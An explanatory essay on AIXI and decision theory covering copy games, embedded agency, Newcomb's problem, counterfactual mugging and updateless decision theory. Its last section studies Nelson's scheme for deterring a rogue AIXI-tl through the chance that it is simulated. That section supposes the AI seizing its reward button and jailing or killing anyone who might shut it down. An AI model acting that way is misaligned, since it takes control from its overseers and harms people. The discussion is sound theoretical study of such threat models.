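Hutter describes AIXI-tl as "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent within the same limits on time and size. A person who earns 3 where AIXI-tl earns 1 doesn't refute this, because Hutter's theorem compares agents in the same environment. In the copy task, each agent plays its own copy, so the person faces a person and AIXI-tl faces another AIXI-tl. The task does show that the theorem doesn't cover every physical situation someone could put an agent in.

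The programs AIXI-tl consults could include one that imitates a person, and that program would recommend the human solution, which is to cooperate. But AIXI-tl would need a proof of the promised reward before accepting this advice, and the program's argument holds only if the AIXI-tl in the other room also follows it.

People would not necessarily do better. A game theorist who is convinced that defecting is rational will defect against a copy of themselves, and both will get 1. A commenter on Less Wrong complained that Yudkowsky graded minds on a "cherry-picked selection of games", arguing that any feature that helps in one game will hurt in another. Someone replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is hardly an odd choice, since it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. Playing against an exact copy is much less odd for software than for a person, because anyone with access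 to the files can duplicate software.

### Robots that have to change themselves

The argument came back in 2014, when researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to explain why they were not looking for a better approximation of AIXI. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* (Soares, 2014) describes a game in a small simulated world where robots run real programs. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if it can predict that Rob will drop his cargo on the third of five steps.

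This Omega is much less capable than the galactic superintelligence. It has only four states and cannot simulate AIXI-tl, so it checks the first eight slots of Rob's memory and trades only if they contain a short, standard program that will obviously drop the cargo and then wait. To win, Rob must overwrite part of his own program with the standard one and have it return control to him afterwards so that he can collect the $100 cargo.

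AIXI-tl cannot do this however long it trains, because its output only moves the robot and cannot change the program AIXI-tl runs on. None of its available actions wins, so no hypothesis helps it here, whereas a lucky hypothesis could lead AIXI to cooperate in the copy game.

One objector thought this showed only a bad connection between AIXI-tl and its robot, because any mind would fail if its robot couldn't move properly. Soares answered that if you connect the output to the robot's program, the machine may stop being AIXI-tl after one step, and then the theorems about AIXI-tl no longer apply. Another commenter proposed making a backup first, so that AIXI-tl could write a temporary program, run it and then reload itself. This might satisfy Omega, which lets Rob keep whatever he likes in the rest of his memory.

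In Soares's other game, no agent reads anyone's code. Rob and Omega get 2 each if they both cooperate. If Omega cooperates, Rob can exploit it to get 3 and leave it with 0, but this takes a long computation that heats up his hardware. If Omega defects, they get 1 each. A cautious Omega watches Rob's temperature and defects if it rises. In Rob's position, AIXI-tl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle and has no way to stop, so it heats up even when it chooses to cooperate. Omega then defects, and AIXI-tl gets 1 instead of 2.

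A critic pointed out that people can't stop their brains from giving off heat either. Soares thought the comparison was beside the point, since he was asking what an ideal agent should be able to do. Someone else suggested that Rob could run hot in every round and still cooperate, until Omega learned to ignore the temperature. That might work against an Omega that learns, but not against one that has firmly committed to defecting.

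### Can AIXI learn that it has a body?

One objector debated a narrower question at length with Soares and others. AIXI learns by Solomonoff's rule, which should eventually find any pattern that a program can produce. If a robot running AIXI is standing in a room, programs that simulate the room and the robot should predict the camera's pictures well, so the rule should give them more weight. The claim that people can learn a fact about the world that this rule can't seemed to the objector to imply that human learning is uncomputable.

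Soares replied that he had never said the rule couldn't learn such facts. He was objecting to the prior and to AIXI's built-in assumption that it will keep choosing its actions in the same way. He wrote that AIXI might notice that a computer's memory matches its own calculations, but it "wouldn't pay a penny" to protect that memory from a cosmic ray.

The objector himself eventually recognized that a program can simulate the physics of the room only up to the signals that enter the robot's computer. It can't simulate the computer's output because AIXI supplies the next action from outside the simulation. In the copy game, AIXI could examine both machines, find that all their circuits match, and still treat its own next move as not determined by those circuits.

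That year Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, argued more broadly that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because all its hypotheses go on producing observations forever. He said adding programs that stop doesn't solve this, because a program that stops when the anvil lands needs extra bits to encode that condition. Those bits make it less probable under the prior, and nothing AIXI has seen so far can offset that.

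An anonymous specialist in AIXI answered that death need not be a special case. AIXI can consider a future in which it sees a black picture and receives the worst possible reward forever, because that future is computable. An agent that hasn't yet learned about anvils may make a fatal mistake, as a child may. Changes to AIXI's body are computable too. If the command for the left arm starts moving the right arm at cycle 718, that is another environment to learn.

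This seems a good answer about anvils and arms, as long as AIXI can learn about the danger from safer experience, but it works less well for copies. The specialist accepted that AIXI could not understand a change to its actions that no program can compute, and no program can compute another AIXI. AIXI can learn only whatever simpler pattern its copy's behaviour happens to follow, such as the mirror.

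Even an accurate model of physics might not help. *AIXI and Existential Despair* compares two models of a world that contains an agent like AIXI. In the first, the agent's outputs control a particular part of the world. In the second, ordinary physics accounts for everything the agent's hardware does, and the model ignores the agent's outputs. The two predict equally well, but the second is around 10,000 bits shorter, so it gets nearly all the weight. Under that model the agent's choices make no difference, so its decision depends on hypotheses with very little weight, some of them strange, such as one in which the world usually, but not always, ignores the agent's outputs.

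### Reflective oracles

A Bayesian learner can be sure of learning the truth only if its prior gives the truth some weight, which game theorists call having a grain of truth. AIXI's prior has no grain of truth when its environment contains another AIXI. Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses doesn't help, because an agent that reasons over the longer list is a new agent that is not on it. AIXI is also far outside its original list. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no program can approximate AIXI by making guesses that eventually settle on the right action, though a version that accepts slightly less than the best reward can be approximated this way.

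In 2015 researchers at MIRI closed the gap with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. Given a program and a number p, it reports whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This rule prevents a contradiction when a program checks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then does the opposite. The oracle can answer that program at random, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time.

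Reflective AIXI is AIXI built over programs that can use this oracle. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that it is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include a world containing another reflective AIXI. It is also easier to approximate than AIXI has been shown to be, because a program whose answers eventually settle can approximate at least one reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation.

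A reflective AIXI can represent its copy exactly, but it won't necessarily cooperate with it. Even if it knows that its opponent is another reflective AIXI, it holds its prediction of the copy's move fixed while it compares its own moves, and defecting is then better by 1 in the payoff table. Both defect and get 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only its own move, and it's the only one in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2016, Leike and two co-authors extended the work and proved that certain agents that explore enough come close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run. So a better model of the copy is not enough to meet the Golden Law's demand that an agent treat its own choice as evidence.

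### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to make AIXI an embedded agent, which is to have the universal prior predict the whole history, including AIXI's own actions. In the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight when it correctly predicts what the agent does as well as what it sees.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "both players cooperate" and "both players defect", with equal weight. Ordinary AIXI doesn't use its own action as evidence about which is true, so it expects the copy to cooperate half the time:

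| Action | Ordinary AIXI expects | Joint AIXI expects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.5 | 3 |
| Defect | 2.5 | 1 |

Joint AIXI cooperates because its own cooperation rules out the hypothesis that both players defect. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory.

Their main theorem shows what joint AIXI gives up in exchange. It uses a very simple environment in which each action is 0 or 1, there is nothing to observe, and the reward equals the action. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this pattern, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of matching rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI can't fail in this way, because the pattern is one of its hypotheses and dominance protects it whatever the actions are.

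An exact copy also looks like an echo to a player in repeated rounds. Joint AIXI can therefore reason better about a copy it already believes in, but ordinary AIXI has a stronger guarantee of learning to predict one. Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities so that they add up to one recovers much of the missing guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, though they don't say how soon.

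The failure may never happen in practice, because the theorem lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose actions that cause it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had gone much further by defining a measure of intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. In their most extreme model, the agent is only some bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory which assumes so little can tell us much about intelligence.

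### A prior over worlds that contain the agent

The most ambitious attempt so far combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Google that includes Hutter, describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent and everything around it. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. Oracles of the kind MIRI introduced ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, even when that universe contains other agents of the same type. Such an agent can cooperate with its twin in a single Prisoner's Dilemma because it expects its twin to decide as it does.

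Meulemans and colleagues also argue that the expectation comes from the universal prior. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits and adding a second copy takes 20, then a universe with two copies takes 1,020 bits, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes 2,000, so the prior favours the copies by 2^980 to 1. They prove that an agent with a universal prior over universes always expects some connection between its own behaviour and the rest of the world.

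This is the closest anyone has come to proving the Golden Law from program lengths. But "some connection" can be very slight, and cooperating in the table above requires a probability of more than two thirds that the other player will match you. Program lengths can also count against cooperating. If a machine that always defects takes only 15 bits to describe, it is 32 times as likely as a copy under the prior, so the agent should expect the simple machine before it sees any evidence.

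Their main result about behaviour is that these agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs need not lead to cooperation. For example, an agent might give a probability of 98.9 per cent to "we both defect", 0.1 per cent to "we both cooperate" and 1 per cent to "a fault in my hardware makes me cooperate while my copy defects". If it considers cooperating, it judges the fault ten times as likely as mutual cooperation, so it expects a reward of only 3/11, or about 0.27. It therefore defects, gets the reward of 1 it predicted, and never finds out that if it had cooperated, its copy would have too.

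## How do agents choose when Omega predicts them, and how much weight does Omega get?

The Omega that checked eight slots of Rob's memory was a very weak predictor. In most puzzles Omega can foresee almost anything an agent will do, and the agent's reward depends on the prediction. The oldest of these puzzles comes from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Laboratory in California, who never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to discuss it in print, as the lecture *Newcomb’s problem* explains, in a paper of 1969. Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". Newcomb himself saw no point in fighting a God-like being, according to Wolpert and Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?*

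### Newcomb's problem

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega sets down two boxes and flies away. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque, and Omega has put $1,000,000 inside if it predicted that you would take only box B, or nothing if it predicted that you would take both. You can now take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

| Your choice | Omega predicted correctly | Omega was wrong |
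|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose Omega is right with probability p whether you take one box or both. One-boxing then earns $1,000,000p on average, and two-boxing earns $1,000p + $1,001,000(1 − p), or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p. The two are equal when p is 0.5005, a figure that *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem* also gives. If Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing earns $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000.

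Omega therefore needs to predict only slightly better than a coin toss. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that spouses, employers and parents often predict other people better than that, and that someone with an AI's source code might do far better.

This calculation treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box, as evidential decision theory does. In causal decision theory, your choice can't affect what is in the box, because Omega has already left. If q is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing earns $1,000,000q and two-boxing earns $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so Omega's accuracy doesn't affect the choice.

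The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends two-boxing in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), though he accepts that most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent one-boxing.

Yudkowsky thought rational agents should win, and that two-boxers were losing. He quoted a defence by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a two-boxer called Rachel admits that she would be richer if she were the type of person who takes one box. But she isn't, so she expects box B to be empty and takes the $1,000. In Joyce's view, Rachel envies the one-boxer's options, not the one-boxer's choice. Yudkowsky replied that this defence would be fair if Omega rewarded people for a gene, or for choosing the last option in alphabetical order. But Omega looks only at which boxes you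 will take, and you can take whichever you like.

Much of this dispute is about when to evaluate the choice. If Omega has already filled one box or left it empty, taking both boxes adds $1,000. Someone designing an agent that Omega has not yet examined should make it a one-boxer, and causal theorists agree. Yudkowsky concluded that a two-boxing AI that expected to meet Omega would rewrite itself to one-box.

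In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can make such a commitment by paying $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent signs if Omega has not yet made its prediction, then one-boxes and ends up with $700,000. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract, since it expects to one-box anyway.

Evidential agents run into trouble of their own in another example from the same paper, in which half of all people carry a parasite that makes them fond of cats. Of those infected, 80 per cent would pet a kitten, compared with 20 per cent of healthy people. Petting the kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. An evidential agent reasons that if it pets the kitten it is probably infected, so it expects −7 from petting and −2 from not petting. It leaves the kitten alone, although petting can't infect anyone. A causal agent expects −4 from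 petting and −5 from not petting, so it pets the kitten.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wanted a theory that one-boxes but gives the causal answer in cases like the kitten's. As with his Golden Law, the agent treats its choice as the result of a calculation that Omega also performs. In 2015, Everitt and colleagues thought nobody had yet stated this theory in explicit mathematics. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still describes both causal and evidential agents as misrepresenting the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

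### What does Omega know?

In the classic version, Omega knows your decision procedure and all its inputs, so it can run the procedure and see the result. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, describes a superintelligent Predictor that has played hundreds of times and never been wrong. The puzzle assumes that Omega exists and is accurate, and nobody derived either assumption from the universal prior.

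Someone who watched Omega play could learn that it was accurate. After 100 correct predictions, the hypothesis that Omega is always right gains a factor of 2^100 over the hypothesis that it guesses at random, enough to offset a program 100 bits longer. But the same record fits an Omega that plays only with people it finds easy to predict, or one that secretly empties box B when you reach for box A. In the second case, taking box A causes box B to be empty, so even a causal decision theorist should one-box.

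A more realistic Omega has a lot of data about you but can't be certain what you will choose. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) considers an Omega that knows everything you know and more. It calculates the probability that you will one-box, then puts the money in box B with that probability. Hoang shows that if you reason evidentially, your better choice depends on how much more you think Omega knows about your decision than you do.

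Suppose you think you are equally likely to one-box or two-box, and you expect Omega's extra data to move its estimate of the chance that you one-box to 0.6 or 0.4. Its estimate will tend to be 0.6 when you are going to one-box, so box B is full 52 per cent of the time if you one-box and 48 per cent if you two-box. That difference is worth $40,000, which is more than the $1,000 in box A, so one-boxing is the better choice. If the extra data would move the estimate only to 0.51 or 0.49, the difference is worth $400, which is less than the $1,000. If Omega knows nothing about you that you don't, its estimate always matches yours and one-boxing gains nothing.

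An Omega that knows your beliefs can also set a problem that, by your own estimate, you will probably get wrong. In Hoang's example there are n boxes, and Omega puts the prize in one that you think you have at most a 1/n chance of choosing. With ten boxes, you must think it at least 90 per cent likely that you will pick a box without the prize, even if you know exactly how Omega works. AIXI avoids this result only because Hutter's framework doesn't let the environment base rewards on AIXI's uncertainty about its own next action.

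### What would AIXI do?

Everitt and colleagues extend both decision theories to agents that act repeatedly, which makes it possible to compare them with AIXI. Each agent has beliefs about a hidden state, such as the contents of box B. Before each action, the sequential causal agent uses only the history so far to estimate the hidden state. The sequential evidential agent also counts the action it is about to take. (A further evidential version counts its whole plan for the future, but in a single round of Newcomb's problem this makes no difference.)

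AIXI resembles the causal agent because the action it is considering doesn't change the weights of its environment programs. Wyeth and Hutter describe its standard mixture of environments as "explicitly causal". Their joint AIXI, which is evidential, would one-box if it believed Omega's predictions usually match its actions.

It doesn't follow that ordinary AIXI would two-box. Some of its environment programs can make the contents of box B depend on the action:

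| AIXI's hypothesis | Takes box B | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Box B is already full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box B is already empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| The choice determines what is in box B | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is better for AIXI if it gives the last hypothesis a probability above 0.001. If the program for that hypothesis has 1/512 of the combined weight of the other two, a difference of nine bits, its probability is 1/513 and AIXI one-boxes. If the difference is ten bits, the probability is 1/1,025 and AIXI two-boxes.

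People online disagreed about which hypothesis would get the weight. AIXI should have learned from ordinary physics that the contents of sealed boxes don't depend on what someone does next, and a program that makes an exception for Omega's boxes needs extra bits. But AIXI can't see inside box B until it has chosen, so a program can leave the contents undecided until it reads the action, without contradicting anything AIXI has observed. Ten bits is a small difference between programs of this size, and the choice of universal machine could easily reverse it.

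If AIXI plays many times and tries both choices, it should learn to one-box. Each game halves the relative weight of a hypothesis in which a coin toss decides whether box B is filled, so 20 games offset a 20-bit difference in program length. AIXI would then take one box because it wrongly believed that this choice causes the money to be in box B, much as it might cooperate with its copy because it mistook the copy for a mirror.

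Hutter assumes a computable environment, so an Omega within it can't run AIXI, which is uncomputable, and would need a shortcut to predict its choice. For example, if Omega could prove from AIXI's history that AIXI gives the last hypothesis too little weight, it could predict that AIXI will two-box.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent gets the million because its choice is evidence about a box it has not yet opened. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, removes this advantage by telling the agent the outcome before it chooses. Omega says that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. Omega is honest, and the agent will never meet it again.

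Paying now gets you nothing. Judged before the toss, however, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. You would have wanted to sign a contract to pay, but you hadn't heard of the game until the coin had landed. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both refuse to pay. The evidential agent already knows that the coin came up tails, so its choice is no longer evidence about anything it cares about.

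One argument for paying starts with the case where the coin comes up heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay after tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that sort of person has to pay when the coin comes up tails.

A reader offered a version without Omega. Only two $100 lottery tickets are left, and one of them wins $10,000. Your neighbour buys one for you while you are out, it loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people who answered thought you should pay him, but others pointed out that you will still live next to him, so paying him has ordinary benefits that paying Omega lacks.

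*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* questions where the one-half probabilities in the calculation come from. They describe what you knew before Omega told you the result. Once you know the coin came up tails, its probability is 1, and the usual rules of probability give no reason to go back to one half. Anyone who pays must act on the probabilities they held before learning the result.

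Nesov's puzzle also assumes that you believe Omega completely. When one reader replaced the $100 payment with murdering 15 people, another answered that at such stakes you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. A third noted that the same could be said of meeting Omega at all. These replies challenge the assumption but don't refute Nesov's calculation.

### Choosing a rule for every world

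In his April 2002 reply to Hutter, Dai had argued that an agent's goals should be able to concern the inner workings of its environment, not just the information it receives, because people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed an agent that has such goals and pays Omega.

The agent is a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. It has a list of world programs P1, P2 and so on, each of which may run S, and a utility function over what happens when those programs run. For each possible Y, the agent computes how the worlds would turn out if S returned Y on input X, and it picks the Y with the best result. This approach became known as updateless decision theory because the agent never removes a world from its list after an observation.

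Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands one way, the world program runs the agent's program, S, and takes the $100 if S agrees to pay. If it lands the other way, the world program calls a function that predicts what S would have done and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If the prediction is always right, paying leaves the agent with an average of ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing leaves it with $100. The difference is $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure. If the function is right with probability p, paying is better whenever p is above 0.505.

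In this first version, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received. Dai later changed it to choose a rule that gives an output for every possible input. This helps when S runs in several places that have to coordinate. If two copies in rooms marked 1 and 2 get a reward only for giving different answers, the rule "A in room 1, B in room 2" earns it, whereas copies that choose separately might give the same answer. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the calculation, in which the agent finds the rule f with the highest expected utility before looking at any input, and then returns f(X).

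Dai left open how much weight each world should get. With the universal prior's weights, the agent would choose the rule f that maximises

Σ 2^(-ℓ(P)) × U(P, f), summed over the world programs P,

where ℓ(P) is the length of P and U(P, f) is the utility of that world if S follows f. This assumes that the agent values what happens in each world independently of the others, which Dai's general version doesn't require.

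Using the formula also requires predicting how each world would turn out under each rule. Dai left these predictions to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that he did not know how to build. Translating what people want into preferences about world programs was another open problem.

### A predictor that rewards the opposite

The weights matter when different worlds reward opposite behaviour. In Dai's code, the line that awards the $10,000 checks whether the prediction equals "give $100". Changing the comparison from "==" to "!=" makes the same predictor reward agents that would refuse. Both symbols are two characters long, so assume that the two worlds have programs of equal length, say 300 bits, and that the agent sees the same input in both when it has to decide. Relative to keeping the original $100 and winning nothing, the average results are:

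| Rule | Original world | Reversed world | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | −$50 | $4,900 |
| Refuse | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The two prizes cancel exactly, and the agent refuses because paying costs money in both worlds. Each world has a weight of only 2^(-300), but multiplying both scores by the same number doesn't change which is larger. If the reversed program is one bit longer, the original world counts twice as much as the reversed one. Paying then scores 9,850 and refusing 5,000, so the agent pays.

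An honest Omega that explained its rules would break this tie, because the agent could pay in one world and refuse in the other. Readers of Nesov's post had already thought of a predictor that preserves the tie. "No-mega" never asks anyone for money. It predicts whether you would have paid Omega if you had met Omega instead, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused. Listening carefully to Omega doesn't help, because No-mega rewards agents who would refuse in exactly that situation.

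If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so you should pay only if p is below about 33 per cent. (The commenter who first worked this out got 9/29, or 31 per cent, by entering the $100 as $1,000.) If No-mega's program is one bit longer than Omega's, refusing is still slightly better, with a weighted value of 10,000 against 9,900 for paying. If it is two bits longer, paying is better.

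Defenders of paying answered that the puzzle says you have met Omega, whereas No-mega is only an invented possibility. An updateless agent can't ignore No-mega on that ground, because it doesn't discard worlds after an observation. A better reply is that No-mega's world should have the longer program, and so less weight, because it has to describe Omega's offer as well as No-mega's own rule. Another reader added "Metanomega", which gives $10,000 to people who would have paid. If it has the same weight as No-mega, the two cancel, leaving Omega's $4,950 as the reason to pay.

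This cancellation depends on which beings we imagine. Another reader suggested one that kills your family unless you choose options alphabetically. To know which choice is best under the universal prior, we would have to add up the effects of every predictor that a program can describe, and nobody in these discussions tried. An AI that behaves well in case a simulator rewards it faces the same problem, since some other simulator might reward it for behaving badly. A predictor that takes a longer program to describe gets less weight, but it can make up for this by offering more money, which becomes a serious problem when payoffs are vast.

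### Are the weights beliefs or preferences?

If one or two bits can decide whether to pay, it matters where the weights come from. The rule 2^(-length) depends on the choice of universal machine. Wyeth and Hutter's definition of the universal distribution also allows a numbered list of hypotheses in which the i-th has weight 1/(i(i + 1)), giving 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. If Omega's world were tenth on such a list and No-mega's eleventh, Omega's would have 1.2 times the weight, and swapping them would reverse the ratio.

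Dai's design suggests that the weight of a world may measure how much the agent cares about what happens there, not how likely the world is to be real. He describes the list as the programs that the agent "cares about". On this view, someone who cares twice as much about No-mega's world as about Omega's makes no factual mistake. There is then no more a correct set of weights than a correct set of preferences, and we can use a program-length prior to predict what an agent will do only if the agent happens to care about simple worlds.

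This objection is weaker for ordinary worlds, where evidence still has its usual effect. If a world never gives S the input X and contains nothing that predicts S's response to X, that response changes nothing in that world, so the world does not affect which response is best. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent that never updates but picks the best rule for predicting the draws gives red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as a Bayesian would. Odd starting weights on ordinary worlds therefore lose their influence as observations accumulate.

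No-mega's world stays in the agent's calculation because No-mega rewards S for what S would do on input X, even if it never gives S that input. No observation can reduce that world's influence, so its starting weight matters for as long as the agent exists.

Dai suggested in the comments under his post that S should do what its creator would have written in a giant table with an entry for every possible input. The answer then depends on the creator's own beliefs and decision theory, and one reader called the proposal "pass the buck" decision theory. A creator who reasons causally would build an AI that one-boxes when Omega makes its prediction after the AI is finished. But if Omega had made its prediction before the programming began, the same creator would see no benefit in paying and would write "give $0".

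### When the agent can simulate Omega

So far Omega has known more than the agent. Suppose instead that the agent has enough computing power to run Omega's program and find out what Omega predicted before choosing.

Calculating Omega's prediction is like looking inside box B. Everitt and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look for free. Their evidential agent chooses not to. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, the agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing without looking. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it finds, because the contents are no longer in doubt and box A adds $1,000. In their model, looking is not itself evidence about the contents, so the agent expects only $501,000 if it looks. An agent that can calculate Omega's prediction, however, may find it hard to avoid learning what is in the box.

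Omega can take advantage of this even if it is much less powerful than the agent. It might reason that the agent will work out the prediction, treat it as settled and take both boxes, and so leave box B empty. The agent then runs Omega's program, learns that the box is empty, takes both and gets $1,000. A simpler agent that can't run Omega's program gets $1,000,000 if Omega can tell that it will take only box B. In Hibbard's contests between predictors and evaders, extra computing power helped the evader, which gained from being unpredictable, but here it costs the agent $999,000 because the agent gains from being predictable.

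An agent that follows Dai's design can still fall into the trap, because it sets aside its observations when choosing a rule but still uses what it has calculated. If its mathematical intuition subroutine has already worked out that Omega's program returns "two-box", then box B is empty under every rule the agent considers, and taking both boxes looks best. To avoid this, the agent would have to choose its rule before doing that calculation. But it needs some calculation to compare rules, and Dai's post doesn't specify where it should stop.

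An agent that expects to meet Omega could replace itself with a one-line program that takes only box B. Even an Omega with very little computing power can easily check such a program, but the agent must make the change before Omega looks.

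## Could a rogue AI be deterred by the chance that it is simulated?

Omega can predict an agent by running a copy of it, and the copy may be unable to tell that it is a copy. In 2007 Rolf Nelson, a contributor to the SL4 list, saw this as a way to restrain an AI that people could no longer control. Before anyone built such an AI, people would promise that if they built a Friendly AI instead, they would have it simulate the rogue AIs they might have built and reward the ones that spared people. A real rogue AI that had read the promise would have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations.

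Nelson's first example was an AI whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. In 2040 it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson promises that if a Friendly AI arrives in 2040 instead, he will ask it in about 2050 to create the rogue AI, with the beliefs and observations the rogue AI would have had. He will shut this copy down before it finishes its number if it tries to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it makes itself friendly.

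### Alice, Bob and the coin

Nelson (2007), in *AIXI, draft 0.21*, gave a more exact version with AIXI-tl as the rogue. Alice and Bob each offer to build a Friendly AI. Alice is a super-genius and would succeed, while Bob would build AIXI-tl by mistake. Nobody can find out which of them is the super-genius until it is too late, so they toss a coin to decide who builds the AI. This seems to give humanity a 50 per cent chance of getting a Friendly AI.

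If Bob wins and nobody has prepared for it, AIXI-tl tricks people into building robots that hold down its reward button, then jails or kills anyone who might dismantle them. Nelson sets the value of this outcome to AIXI-tl at 1. In what he calls the "Grudgingly Friendly Outcome", AIXI-tl still takes control and builds its robots, but lets people live as they like wherever that poses no substantial risk to it. He sets the value of this outcome to AIXI-tl at 0.999.

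Before the toss, Alice announces what she will do if she wins. Her Friendly AI will build an AIXI-tl and feed it the observations it would have received if Bob had won. It will cut off the reward unless AIXI-tl chooses the grudgingly friendly outcome. AIXI-tl gets the same inputs whoever wins, so it must act the same way in both cases:

| AIXI-tl's action | Bob won (real world) | Alice won (simulation) |
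|---|---|---|
| Spares people | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Takes over | 1 | 0 |

If p is the probability that Alice won, taking over is worth 1 − p on average and sparing people is worth 0.999. AIXI-tl therefore spares them if p is above 0.001.

Program length supplies p. Suppose the shortest program for the world in which Alice won is d bits longer than the one for the world in which Bob won. The odds on Alice are then 2^(-d) to 1, and AIXI-tl spares people if

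2^(-d) > 0.001/0.999, or d < log2 999 ≈ 9.96.

Nelson rounds this to 10 bits. If the difference is 9 bits, p is 1/513 and AIXI-tl spares everyone. If it is exactly 10 bits, p is 1/1,025 and taking over is very slightly better.

He expected the difference to be small. Both programs contain the same laws of physics and the same history up to the toss, and "Alice won" takes no longer to write than "Bob won". Each program then has to locate AIXI-tl's inputs and outputs within the world. One might look for the first powerful AI ever built, and the other for the second. If this makes the simulation's program one bit longer, AIXI-tl gives the simulation a probability of one third and has an overwhelming reason to behave.

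People can also deter AIXI-tl with a longer simulation program if they ask for less. If sparing them reduces its reward by only a millionth, the program can be almost 20 bits longer.

The derivation needs generous assumptions. Nelson assumes that a law of nature makes every copy of AIXI-tl indestructible, and that the world is orderly enough for AIXI-tl to find the right programs for it quickly. He also assumes that AIXI-tl weighs programs for worlds, as AIXI does, instead of candidate agents. The ten-bit margin is so small that the choice of universal machine could determine the result.

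### What it costs to find an observer

Nelson noted that his way of counting bits resembled UDASSA, a theory based on Dai's ideas from the everything-list. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, explains that the name combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self selection assumption". The theory keeps Dai's idea of weighting moments of experience by the universal prior, and adds that you should expect to find yourself in a moment with a high weight.

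A program could print your current experience directly, but it would have to contain every detail. Finney suspected that most of the weight comes from programs with two parts. The first part runs a universe in which observers evolve, and the second locates one of them. If the laws of physics take 500 bits and the location takes 300, the whole program takes 800 bits, far fewer than a description of a brain would need.

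The length of the second part depends on how much of the universe the observer takes up. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney credits Dai with the rule that a universe contributes weight to an observer in proportion to its own weight and to the fraction of its resources that the observer uses. Locating something that fills one part in 2^300 of a universe takes about 300 bits. If the universe contains 1,024 copies of it, locating any one of them is enough, which takes ten fewer bits.

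Alice's Friendly AI could therefore compensate for a simulation being hard to locate by running it many times. A thousand copies would offset about as many bits as Nelson's whole margin.

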